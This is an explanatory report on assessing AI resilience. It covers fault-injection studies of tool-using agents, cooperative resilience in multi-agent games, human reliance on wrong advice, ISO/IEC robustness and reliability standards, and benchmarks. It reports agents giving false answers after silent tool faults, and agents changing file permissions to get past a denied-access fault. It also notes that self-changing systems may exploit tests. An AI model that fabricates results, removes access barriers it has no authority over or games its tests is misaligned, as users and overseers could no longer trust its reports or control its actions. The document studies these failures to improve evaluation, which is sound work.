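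| Gemini 3.1 Pro, hint | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.3 | 18.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hint | 44.5 | 48.8 | 24.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |

Without the hint, Qwen had a fault robustness ratio of 1 for temporary visible faults, although it failed more than half of its tasks. All three models did very badly with silent faults.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) investigated the reason. They gave four models 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine kinds of fault in 2,100 runs. They compared each final answer with the known correct one and separated false answers from honest failures, in which the agent reports a problem or gives no result.

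| Model | False answer | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

DeepSeek and Claude Haiku recovered almost equally often, but Haiku gave more than three times as many false answers. Someone who relies on the agent would care about this difference, which a recovery rate does not measure.

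The worst fault was a tool that returned only part of the data, which led to false answers in 38.3% of runs. In one case, an agent added up half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the system denied permission to read a file, 78.1% of runs ended in honest failure. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times gave false answers in only 7.0% of runs. When the data was partial or corrupted, agents mostly accepted the first response and carried on.

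To check whether the tool's output caused the false answers, Kaynar and colleagues changed only that output and kept the point of failure the same. Agents answered falsely in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in 16.0% when it returned a message that the data were unavailable.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measures separately whether models notice a fault, change their plan and recover. Six models did 24 tasks in 1,920 trials, and the analysis covers the 1,694 trials that were undisturbed or in which the planned fault occurred. The models treated the tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a visible error and 58.8% of those with a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly, so part of the 58.8% may be false alarms.

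Noticing a problem was only loosely connected to recovering from it. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed the problem and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. This comparison mixes different faults, and the wrong values were the hardest to notice but among the easiest to recover from. Among trials with the same fault, agents that noticed the problem recovered more often, but the link weakened once Kraishan also accounted for the model. Models with an extra reasoning phase noticed fewer problems than their counterparts without one, but changed their plans more often and recovered about as often.

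It isn't clear how much instructions help. The hint in *When Tools Fail* made a large difference, but it also revealed what the test was about. Kraishan asked one pair of models to check every tool result and found that they were no better at noticing problems. In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, instructing agents to be honest reduced false answers from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it didn't help when the data was partial, presumably because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

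*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested recovery advice on agents that edit files and issues in GitLab, a platform for software projects. In three comparisons with a neutral reminder, the advice changed the success rate by −8.3, 0 and +1.1 percentage points. A revised version of the advice did better on six related tasks, with 161 successes in 192 runs compared with 142. An assessor should therefore finalize the prompt before the test and publish it with the result.

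Most of these models are small or several months old, so the exact rates will soon be out of date. Gupta found that two of the models, Sol and Claude, already completed the recoverable cases without the revised advice. The gap between visible and silent faults may last longer, because an agent can notice a silent fault only if something else it knows contradicts the tool's output.

### Recoveries that only look like recoveries

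Many of these measures require a judgment about what an agent did, and researchers often have another language model make it. Kaynar and colleagues had two models sort 216 runs into categories such as "retry loop" and "drift". The models agreed on 67% of the runs, a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They agreed on 94%, a kappa of 0.91, when they checked the final answers against known correct ones. Kraishan similarly found that a model and a person agreed fairly well on whether an agent had noticed a problem (0.69), but less well on whether it had explained the problem away (0.47 when sorting into three categories).

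Two judges can also agree and both be wrong, so a sample of human judgements is still useful. The household-robot framework is more exposed to this problem because its measure of stability uses a language model's scores. A judge that favours one robot's style of planning could change the ranking.

An agent's own report is even weaker evidence. The agent that reported $32,000 in revenue would count as recovered if the tester read only its final message. A tester can also inspect the result directly, as Gupta did with the files and issues. But checking only the files would miss errors that appear only in the final message. In Kraishan's experiment, an agent counted as recovered if it left the simulated environment in the same state as an undisturbed run, even if it passed a wrong number on to the user. Agents therefore "recovered" from wrong values in 60.4% of trials, close to the 63.3% agreement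 between two undisturbed runs.

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor. It uses ordinary code to check whether the values in an answer appeared in any tool's output, and it uses a stronger language model to watch the agent's steps. The monitor raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut false answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. When the agent received only partial data, false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total calculated from half the rows is consistent with the rows the agent received.

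Whether an agent could have known better depends on what it saw after the fault. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may reveal the correct information before the agent acts, reveal it only afterwards, or never reveal it. Two runs with the same fault and the same wrong answer can therefore support very different conclusions about the agent. To distinguish such runs, testers can record when the correct information first became available.

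Retries cause a different problem when an action is irreversible. Suppose the assistant sends an invitation to 200 people, the mail server delivers it, and the confirmation gets lost. The assistant sees a timeout and tries again. The log shows a fault followed by a success, but all 200 people have received the invitation twice. Retrying a bank transfer in the same situation would send the money twice.

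Common test designs can miss duplicate actions caused by retries. In *When Tools Fail*, a call that hits a fault gets a prepared response and never reaches the tool. A failed email was therefore never sent, so retrying is harmless and is the best strategy for a temporary fault. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) discourages endless retries by setting explicit budgets for its agents, but an agent with a budget of three calls can still make the same payment three times. A tester should include a fault in which the action succeeds and only the confirmation is lost, then count the invitations sent or payments made. A good agent would check whether the first attempt worked before trying again.

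An agent can also recover by removing the obstacle. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek's rate of correct recovery from denied permissions rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing permissions is an impressive repair if the agent has authority over the files but a security breach if it doesn't, so the test has to specify which repairs the agent may make.

### Recovery in groups of agents

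When several agents share a resource they all need, each can do its own job well while together they use it up. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) defines cooperative resilience as a group's ability to sustain its collective performance through coordinated behaviour when something disturbs it.

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a computer game where players harvested apples from six trees. Apples grew back, but a tree disappeared once someone took its last apple. A program that harvested greedily disturbed the group throughout the game. The researchers also removed apples at random one to three times per game, with each apple having a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of being removed.

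The score compares performance with an undisturbed baseline. For each indicator, it is meant to work like this:

 ρ = (t₀ + F × t₁ + R × t₂) / (t₀ + t₁ + t₂)

Here t₀ is the time before the disruption, t₁ is the time from the disruption to the lowest point, and t₂ is the time from the lowest point to the end. F and R are the average ratios of disturbed to baseline performance during t₁ and t₂. The printed formula uses the area under the ratio instead of the average. The researchers intend a group that matches its baseline to score 1, but it generally would not if the area were used.

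The time before the disruption counts as perfect, so the same drop gives a higher score if it comes later. A group that falls to half its baseline and stays there scores 0.75 if the disruption comes halfway through the game and 0.95 if it comes with a tenth of the game left.

The researchers calculate ρ for the number of apples, the number of surviving trees, how equally the players share the harvest and how long they wait between apples. They combine the four scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Three scores of 1 and one of 0.25 give 0.57, while their ordinary average is 0.81. This suits a shared resource, because a fair distribution of apples does not make up for the loss of the trees.

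People kept high scores even in the harshest conditions, whether or not they could talk to each other. The GPT-4 agents deteriorated sharply when they couldn't communicate and did better when they could, but still scored below people. People tended to leave the last apple on a tree, while the agents took it. GPT-4 is an old model, so this is weak evidence about current agents.

The comparison also depends on the baseline. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used the median of the four groups' typical performance as the baseline for every group, because groups with different baselines would be hard to compare. But a group that manages the trees better even without a disruption then scores higher, even if it is no more resilient. Adding a weak fifth group could also lower the baseline and raise the other groups' scores. Reporting each group's undisturbed performance next to its score would help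 readers separate skill from resilience.

An earlier study, *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024), found that agents trained by trial and error generally did better than language-model agents. Larger disruptions didn't always lower scores. With two disruptions, the trial-and-error agents scored lower when each apple had a 30% chance of removal than when the chance was 50%. The study suggests that the agents' dynamics and variation between games contributed to this, so a tester would need many games to tell a real effect from chance.

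### People who get wrong advice

An agent's false answer does less harm if the reader catches the error. FAIREST's human-AI teaming phase already includes the operator in the test, and *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* offers a way to measure how well people cope. The paper reanalyses five earlier studies with 1,074 participants.

When the AI's quality changes temporarily, the framework plots a person's performance over time, much like a system's performance curve. In a chess study, participants faced 30 positions, and for one group the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth. This group chose good moves 69.6% of the time just before the change, 20.8% over the next five positions, and 32.8% over the last five. On average, they kept 38.5% of their earlier performance.

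The earlier performance included the benefit of good advice. Someone who rejected every suggestion right after the change would still lose that benefit, so the score combines the loss of good advice with the harm from bad advice. Ten positions are also too few to show whether people would eventually have recovered.

The framework has another form for occasional wrong advice, which avoids the problem by asking for a person's own answer first. On the cases in which the AI is wrong, B⁻ is the share of right answers before the advice and CP⁻ the share after it. The effect of the advice is the difference:

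 Δ⁻ = CP⁻ − B⁻

In a study of art judgements, accuracy on these cases fell from 51.2% to 34.0% (Δ⁻ = −17.2 percentage points). On skin cases, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 43.9% among participants who averaged more than 15 years' experience in dermatology. The smaller drop may reflect their expertise, but the tasks also differed.

Measuring people's accuracy before they receive advice can change the conclusion about how vulnerable they are to wrong advice. In a trip-planning study, accuracy after wrong advice ranged from 20.9% to 72.1% across six conditions, but most of this difference existed before the advice. On average, accuracy fell only from 47.3% to 45.7%.

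Knowing their own limits doesn't necessarily help people resist wrong advice either. In a logical-reasoning study, a tutorial improved people's estimates of their own performance but hardly changed their accuracy after wrong advice (estimated effect −1.4 points, 95% confidence interval −8.9 to +6.0).

### Why the benefit of right advice belongs beside it

The easiest way to get a perfect Δ⁻ is to ignore the AI. Suppose three receptionists each predict whether 100 meetings will run over time. An AI assistant's advice is right for 80 meetings and wrong for 20. Before seeing the advice, each receptionist predicts 60% of each group correctly, or 48 of the 80 and 12 of the 20.

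| Receptionist | Right after right advice (of 80) | Right after wrong advice (of 20) | Δ⁻ | Total right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all advice | 48 | 12 | 0 points | 60 |
| Follows most advice | 76 | 7 | −25 points | 83 |
| Judges each case | 74 | 11 | −5 points | 85 |

The receptionist who ignores all advice is the most resilient by Δ⁻ alone, although the other two get at least 23 more meetings right. The one who follows most advice gains 35 points when the assistant is right and loses 25 points when it is wrong. If these effects stay the same and all errors matter equally, following most advice is better when the assistant is right more than about 42% of the time. If a wrong prediction could delay an operation, avoiding the extra errors might justify giving up some of the benefit.

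Real participants in the art study showed the same trade-off. Those who did better after wrong advice tended to do worse on the 19 cases with right advice (correlation −0.42). An interface that warns people about every suggestion could therefore improve Δ⁻ just by making them ignore the AI. The test should also report how much people gain from right advice, measured the same way from their answers before and after. For the three receptionists, that gain is 0, 35 and 32.5 points.

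## How robustness and reliability assessments differ from resilience assessment

Engineers tested AI systems for robustness and reliability before anyone proposed a resilience standard, so a supplier may offer those test results as evidence of resilience. A robustness test measures how much a system's output changes when conditions change. A reliability assessment estimates the probability that the system will run for a given time without failing. Both can contribute to a resilience assessment, but neither covers how the system returns to normal operation.

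### The ISO/IEC 24029 series on robustness

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, whose settings come from training on examples. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), the overview in the three-part 24029 series, describes three groups of methods for assessing robustness. Statistical methods measure performance on a set of data. Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement, as in a trial with a few real users, so another team may not get the same result.

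Under all three, the tester states a goal, plans and runs the test, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the network has met the goal. If it hasn't, the tester returns to an earlier step and may change the metrics as well as the test. Changing the metrics at that point carries the same risk as lowering a requirement after seeing the results.

### Proving that an output will not change

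Part 2 of the series (2023) covers formal methods. The tester describes the network as a mathematical function, states a requirement in the same terms, and runs a program that returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer. In ISO/IEC's example, a network that has correctly labelled a photo as a car might be required to give the same label to every version of the photo rotated by up to five degrees.

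Trying every version is usually impossible. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If each pixel could stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, the image would have about 10³⁷⁴ versions. Many verification programs therefore work with ranges of values. They start with the range allowed for each pixel, calculate the range that each unit in the next layer could take, and continue layer by layer to the output.

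Suppose the image shows a 7. If the score for "7" can't fall below 4 and no other digit's score can rise above 3, the label can't change. If the ranges overlap, they may be wider than the true ranges, so the program splits the set of images into smaller sets and recalculates the ranges for each.

These programs compete every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. One set of problems might contain 100 images with 3.6 minutes for each. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and no answer scores zero, so a program should answer only if it is more than about 94% likely to be right. The winner combined range calculations with splitting. Ladner and colleagues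 still call neural network verification an open problem, despite significant recent work.

The main limitation of most proofs is that they cover few inputs. A proof about one photo of a car doesn't extend to other photos. ISO/IEC calls the property proved in such a case local, while a global property holds for all possible inputs. Global properties are easier to define when each input has a meaning, as in a system that prevents aircraft collisions, because engineers can state which values are realistic. It is much harder to specify which combinations of pixels make a realistic photo.

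Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues had difficulty judging counterexamples close to the boundary between two labels, because tiny rounding differences can move them across it. The same problem can arise when a company moves a network to cheaper hardware that rounds more coarsely.

A stable output can still be wrong, as when a network labels every image "car". An assistant that proposes two o'clock one day and three o'clock the next for the same request is unstable, but it still does its job if everyone is free at both times. ISO/IEC therefore treats stability as a strong indicator of robustness, but not as the same thing.

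### Estimating robustness from a sample

Part 3 of the series, a draft dated 8 December 2025, covers statistical methods. ISO/IEC distinguishes robustness within the conditions a network was designed for from robustness outside them. For software that transcribes the German spoken in Germany, a poor microphone is an unusual condition within the intended use. Austrian German is outside the intended use, and testing the software on it can help users know what to expect without implying that the software was designed for it.

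The tester can measure how far performance drops from normal to disturbed data, or count how often a particular change has the wrong effect. For example, a program can swap neighbouring letters in a sentence to imitate typing errors and check whether the output changes. In both cases, ISO/IEC requires the tester to set the threshold beforehand. Where possible, the tester must also try each disturbance separately and then in meaningful combinations. That rule would suit resilience tests too, because an assistant might keep working through a calendar outage or a change in date format but fail when both happen together.

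A sample can also put a limit on the failure rate. Suppose a tester gives a network 300 independently chosen blurred photos and it labels all of them correctly. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be:

 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*, which gives the 3% for 100 passes in the date test.

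This limit applies only to photos chosen in the same way. If all 300 were taken in daylight, the result is no evidence about photos taken at night. If one in ten photos in real use were taken at night and the network mislabeled half of those, its overall failure rate would be at least 5%. The limit also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 photos were 30 frames from each of ten videos, and the network tended to label a video's frames either all correctly or all incorrectly, the tester would effectively have only ten trials, and the limit would be about 26%.

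An average is also a poor guide to how a system will perform against an attacker, who will choose a change that makes it fail. A formal proof rules out failure under every change within its limits, but those limits are usually narrow. ISO/IEC acknowledges that statistical methods are not "sound", meaning they give no guarantee, and recommends them for exploring a wider range of conditions.

### What robustness tests leave out

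Robustness tests compare a network's output under a disturbance with its normal output or with the right answer. They show how far performance drops but not how long it stays down. Suppose two transcription programs get 95% of words right in a quiet room and 80% in a noisy one, so their robustness scores are the same. When the noise stops, one returns to 95% immediately. The other, which had adapted to the noise, stays at 85% for an hour.

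For many neural networks, measuring recovery would add nothing to a robustness assessment. If a network's settings are fixed and it treats each input separately, a noisy recording has no effect on the next one, and performance recovers as soon as the noise stops. Recovery needs to be measured separately when something persists after the disturbance, such as a wrong entry in an agent's memory or a clashing meeting in someone's calendar. Much of what persists is in parts of the AI system outside the network.

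The draft of Part 3 comes closest to assessing resilience in its rules for networks that keep learning. Testers must assess an updated network on both the new data and the old, which could reveal that it had adjusted to the noise but performed worse in quiet rooms. They don't have to measure how long it takes to restore that performance.

ISO/IEC also accepts that an organisation can achieve robustness by handing control to a person when conditions become unusual. The test may then measure how well the system detects those conditions. ISO/IEC doesn't call for timing the handover, just as it doesn't call for timing the backup workflows in TS 25058.

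Reachability, another property in the series, concerns whether an agent's actions can lead it into a particular set of states. An assessor could use it to check whether an agent returns to normal service, but ISO/IEC mainly describes using it to keep agents out of unwanted states. The draft also warns that sampling can miss some sequences of actions that reach those states.

### What a reliability assessment covers

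In October 2024, ISO/IEC circulated the proposal for TS 25570, which would specify metrics and a statistical procedure for assessing reliability. Work began in February 2025, and on 27 May 2026 the project reached stage 20.20, at which a working group studies a working draft. Under the proposal, a committee draft was due in September 2025 and publication in May 2027. The project missed the first date, so publication may well be late too.

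According to the proposal, a reliability assessment does not determine whether an output is factually correct, fair, safe, secure, ethical or robust. Somebody has to decide what counts as a failure before the assessment begins, and the assessment then estimates how often such failures will happen. This is consistent with ISO/IEC's outline from August 2024, which counts overlapping meetings as reliability failures for an AI agent that schedules meetings. If nobody counts unfair or unsafe outputs as failures, a system can produce them every day and still have a perfect reliability record.

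TS 25570 may also leave out recovery. ISO/IEC's quality model lists both robustness and recoverability under reliability, but the proposal refers to other projects for robustness and would use measures of "maturity" for its own assessment. The two measures it names, failure rate and mean time between failures, both describe how often a system fails. TS 25570 could still add recovery time, since ISO/IEC hasn't published the draft.

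### Models of the failure rate

The simplest reliability model assumes a constant failure rate. If a system runs for *m* hours on average between failures, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without one is:

 R(t) = e^(−t/m)

ISO/IEC's outline gives the example of a program that applies business rules in a banking product. After extensive testing, its measured chance of running for one hour without a failure was only 10⁻⁸, or about 18 failures an hour if the failure rate is constant. The developers then set a target of an 85% chance of running for 24 hours without a failure, equivalent to one failure every 148 hours. The model predicted 45 more hidden faults, which the developers found and fixed.

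ISO/IEC reports that the program has run without a failure since then, but does not report how long it has run. About 440 hours (18 days) without a failure would be enough for 95% confidence that it met the target.

The failure rate of this program clearly wasn't constant, because people were fixing it. ISO/IEC's outline therefore lists several models in which the rate changes. They are versions of the nonhomogeneous Poisson process, which treats failures as random events whose average rate can rise or fall, and assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more or less likely. In the Musa-Okumoto model, the rate at time *t* is:

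 λ(t) = a / (1 + abt)

Here *a* is the failure rate at the start and *b* controls how quickly it falls. Suppose a system starts with one failure a day and *b* is 0.1. The rate falls to half its starting value after 10 days and to a tenth after 90. The expected number of failures is about 7 in the first 10 days and 16 in the next 80. The rate never reaches zero, so the total number of failures keeps growing.

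The Gompertz and Weibull models put a ceiling on the total, as if the system started with a limited number of faults. This is plausible for a program whose rules don't change, but less so for a car that keeps encountering new streets. Both models also allow the rate to rise before it falls.

### Self-driving cars in California

The main example in ISO/IEC's outline is a study of self-driving cars, *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021). It uses reports that companies must submit to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The reports record each disengagement, when the software gives up control or the test driver decides to take over. The data cover four companies from December 2017 to November 2019.

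A car can have a disengagement only while it is driving, so the model multiplies the failure rate per thousand miles by the miles each car drove. The last column of the table comes from a 2026 reanalysis of the same data in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*.

| Company | Cars | Miles driven | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Best of the three models | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
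| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,000 | 224 | 0.083 | Gompertz | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279,000 | 154 | 0.120 | Gompertz | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 | Weibull | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 | Musa-Okumoto | +0.8% |

Hong and colleagues concluded that the cars' reliability had improved overall. By the end, Waymo and Cruise had about 0.05 disengagements per thousand miles. Pony AI's estimated rate fell from 10 to about 0.1, but all of its events in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little. Zoox showed no improvement.

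ISO/IEC's outline overstates the results when it reports that one of the models fits each company's data well. For Pony AI, all three models differed significantly from the observed number of events. For Waymo, all three fitted almost equally well, so the data gave hardly any reason to prefer one. The choice affects predictions because disengagements eventually stop under the Gompertz model but not under the Musa-Okumoto model.

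The reanalysis also casts doubt on Waymo's improvement. The month-to-month variance in Waymo's data was twice what a Poisson model implies, and in Pony AI's data it was three times what the model implies. Once *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adjusts for this extra variance, Waymo's monthly change could plausibly be anywhere from a 5% fall to a 1% rise. The paper recommends that Waymo keep monitoring instead of reporting progress.

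The disagreement may be partly about the shape of the trend. The parameters Hong and colleagues published imply that Waymo's rate rose from about 0.08 to 0.09 over the first eight months and then fell to 0.06. The reanalysis assumes a steady percentage change each month, so it would partly average out the rise and the fall.

Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of failure. A nervous driver takes over more often, while a dangerous manoeuvre goes unrecorded if the driver doesn't intervene. The data don't include the speed of the car or the type of road. Zoox had about seven times as many disengagements per mile as Waymo, but it tested in downtown San Francisco, so its software wasn't necessarily seven times worse.

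The data include the date of each disengagement but not how long it took before the software could drive again, which is the biggest gap for assessing resilience. If the driver takes over smoothly and the trip continues, the reliability analysis still counts the event as a failure, but a resilience assessment of the car and driver could count it as a success because together they handled the failure well.

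### Equal availability, unequal recovery

Availability is the share of time for which a system is working. If *m* is the mean running time between failures and *r* the mean repair time, then:

 availability = m / (m + r)

Suppose two systems, C and D, each have a constant failure rate. C runs for an average of 99 hours between failures and takes 1 hour to repair, while D runs for an average of 990 hours and takes 10 hours to repair.

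| Measure | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 99% | 99% |
| Chance of 24 hours without a failure | 78% | 98% |
| Time to recover | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Failures per year | About 88 | About 9 |
| Hours out of service per year | About 88 | About 88 |

D is more reliable, but C recovers ten times faster. If both systems stop completely when they fail, D's resilience loss is ten times C's per failure but equal to C's over a year. The two would be equal under a contract that specified only 99% availability.

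The better choice depends on what people use the system for. A research team whose 24-hour calculation has to start again after any interruption should choose D. A clinic that can manage with paper records for up to two hours should choose C, because each of D's failures would last about eight hours longer than the clinic can tolerate.

Reliability also takes longer to test than recovery. To be 95% confident that D averages at least 990 hours between failures, a tester would have to watch it for about 2,970 hours, or four months, without seeing one. Causing failures on purpose wouldn't help, because the tester would then be choosing the failure rate. To test recovery, however, the tester could cause ten failures in D and measure all ten repairs in about 100 hours. This would show only how well D recovers from those failures.

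### Why AI systems strain the models

Reliability models need a clear definition of failure, and people disagree about what counts as failure for AI. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) counts any deviation from expected performance as a failure, including periods when a system is running but gives wrong answers. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* goes further and counts a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound. It also counts a refusal to answer as a success if the system recognises that it lacks support for an answer.

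The scheduling assistant's mean time between failures depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Suppose it handles 60 requests an hour for 100 hours, gets one in 20 wrong as usual, and has one calendar outage. If every wrong booking is a failure, it fails about 300 times, and the mean time between failures is 20 minutes. If only the outage counts, the mean time is about 100 hours. If a failure means that the assistant stops answering, it has none. Any of these definitions could be useful, but a mean time between failures is meaningless unless the definition is stated.

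Estimating a failure rate also requires a measure of use, which is miles for cars and could be hours of work or tool calls for agents. Fifty reported failures would be a rate of 5% over 1,000 tasks but only 0.005% over a million. Public collections of AI incidents rarely include a measure of use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* therefore uses written incident reports to classify causes but not to estimate rates.

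**Silent failures** can inflate a system's recorded availability and mean time between failures. Suppose each of C's failures goes unnoticed for 4.2 days, the average for the silent failures that Paul and Nandy collected. C would then work properly only 49% of the time. But if its log counts the unnoticed days as normal operation and starts timing the repair when somebody notices the failure, its recorded availability would be 99.5%, higher than when people noticed every failure immediately. Its recorded mean time between failures would also double.

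**Correlated errors** violate the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose an office has a second assistant check every booking, and each assistant makes a mistake on 5% of requests. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on one request in 400. If they run on the same language model and make the same mistakes, both are wrong on one in 20. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites recent experiments in which agents using the same model tended strongly to fail together.

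In the simulated driving software that Pan and colleagues tested, an error in one component also made errors in connected components more likely. Models that treated each component separately fitted the data worse than a model that added two rates for each component: one for errors it makes by itself and another that rises after errors elsewhere. Such a model could also help a resilience tester decide which component to disturb, because some failures spread further than others.

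**Changing models** limit how much evidence a tester can collect, because each update makes the old evidence out of date. Suppose a supplier updates a language model every month, in the way the scheduling assistant was silently updated. Even if the model ran for the whole month, about 730 hours, without a failure, a tester could be 95% confident only that the mean time between failures was at least 244 hours. That gives a 91% chance of running for a day without a failure, so the tester could never demonstrate D's 98% before the next update.

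Engineers can carry evidence from one version of a system to the next if they assume that an update changes the failure rate only gradually. This assumption is reasonable for a small repair but risky when the update introduces a new language model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends treating every update as a repair, retesting the affected parts, and comparing the failure rate before and after. It extends this rule to AI systems that change themselves, and recommends that a person confirm the important changes. A higher score after such a change may only mean that the system has learned to exploit the test.

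### Attempts to join the two

In November 2024, Mishra and colleagues proposed a single framework for the reliability and resilience of AI systems. In their framework, reliability covers the period before deployment, when engineers try to prevent failures, and resilience covers the period after it, when the system has to recover from them. Human error falls under both. For computing infrastructure, reliability means planning enough capacity and testing under heavy load, while resilience means dealing with servers that go down.

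The framework's view of AI systems as "better than new" is useful. A repaired pump is usually at best as good as it was before it broke, but a new version of an AI model is supposed to improve on the old one. The framework also accounts for drift, which can make a model worse between versions.

The framework by Mishra and colleagues was less successful in separating reliability from resilience by time. The California study measured reliability on public roads, and testers can measure resilience before deployment by injecting faults. Mishra and colleagues also expected that good reliability work would leave little need for resilience, which seems too optimistic for systems that face disturbances nobody has listed. They demonstrated the framework with status reports from providers such as OpenAI, which are a convenient record of outages but would miss wrong answers that the provider hadn't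 noticed.

Research has since connected the two more closely. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes a 2025 experiment by Faddi and colleagues, who trained a neural network to classify images, attacked it with altered images and retrained it. They modelled both the number of misclassifications and how the network's accuracy fell and recovered. The same tests therefore provided evidence about how often the network failed and how well retraining restored it. The experiment covered one image classifier under two kinds of attack, so it is still unclear how well the method would work for an agent with tools and memory.

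The 2026 paper makes recoverability one of six dimensions of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness, predictability, safety and governability. Its measures of recoverability include the mean time to detect a failure, the mean time to repair it, and how often the system can undo its changes. By this broader definition, much of resilience assessment would be part of reliability assessment.

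ISO/IEC gave reliability and resilience separate specifications, although the same working group is responsible for both. The resilience project started a year after the reliability project. Having separate specifications makes it easier to see that C and D have different strengths, but companies will have to collect much of the same data twice unless the two specifications define failure in the same way.

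An organisation can avoid this by keeping one log. For each failure, the office could record when it began, when somebody noticed it, when normal booking resumed, when the last wrong booking was corrected, and how many requests had come in since the previous failure. The office could then calculate the failure rate, detection time and recovery time from the same entries. It would often have to add the start time later, after working out when a silent failure had begun.

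## How resilience assessment differs from capability benchmarks

A capability benchmark measures how many of a fixed set of tasks a model gets right in good conditions. A resilience assessment compares such results with the system's performance under a disturbance. The scheduling assistant's benchmark score would be 19 correct bookings out of 20, but nobody could predict from that score what would happen when the calendar tool went down.

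A model with a high benchmark score is somewhat more likely to cope well with faults, but models with nearly equal scores can react very differently to the same faults. Benchmark scores are therefore an imperfect substitute for resilience results, though they are much easier to find.

### What repetition reveals

Many benchmarks report the share of tasks that a model solves on a single try. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving a task and each try is independent. The chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is:

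 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

The chance that it succeeds at least once in eight tries is:

 1 − 0.1⁸ = 0.99999999

Researchers write the chance that a model succeeds in all eight attempts at a task as pass^8, and the chance that it succeeds in at least one as pass@8. Pass@8 is useful when someone can check the results before using them. For example, a mathematician with a proof-checking program can let the model try eight times and keep a proof that passes. It is less useful when the model sends out invitations for an office, because the office can't take back a wrong one.

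*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, solved 61% of customer-service tasks on one try and 25% on all eight tries. If the model had had a 61% chance of solving every task on each try, it would have solved only about 2% of them all eight times. It must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. This helps an office that uses the assistant, because it can learn which requests not to give it.

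### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each question in a family four times. Kelly and colleagues estimated this chance from six tries per question.

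| Model | Single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strict score. If their errors had fallen at random, that average would have been about 60%. Across all the models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

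The strict score widens the gaps between models but hardly changes their order. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strict score, yet only two pairs of adjacent models in the ranking of 18 swap places. The strict score therefore gives a buyer little new information about which model is best, but a good deal about how often even the best one will fail.

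Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one earlier model fail, so the 86% is not an estimate for everyday requests. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try. Nobody asked them the same question four times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

The exam doesn't test recovery. Each question is a single message, the models have no tools that could break, and each attempt starts from scratch. The variants aren't disturbances, since they were about as hard as the originals. Suppose two assistants each get 90% right on the first try. One detects all its failures and retries, which brings it to 99%, while the other detects none and stays at 90%. Both would get the same score on an exam like this.

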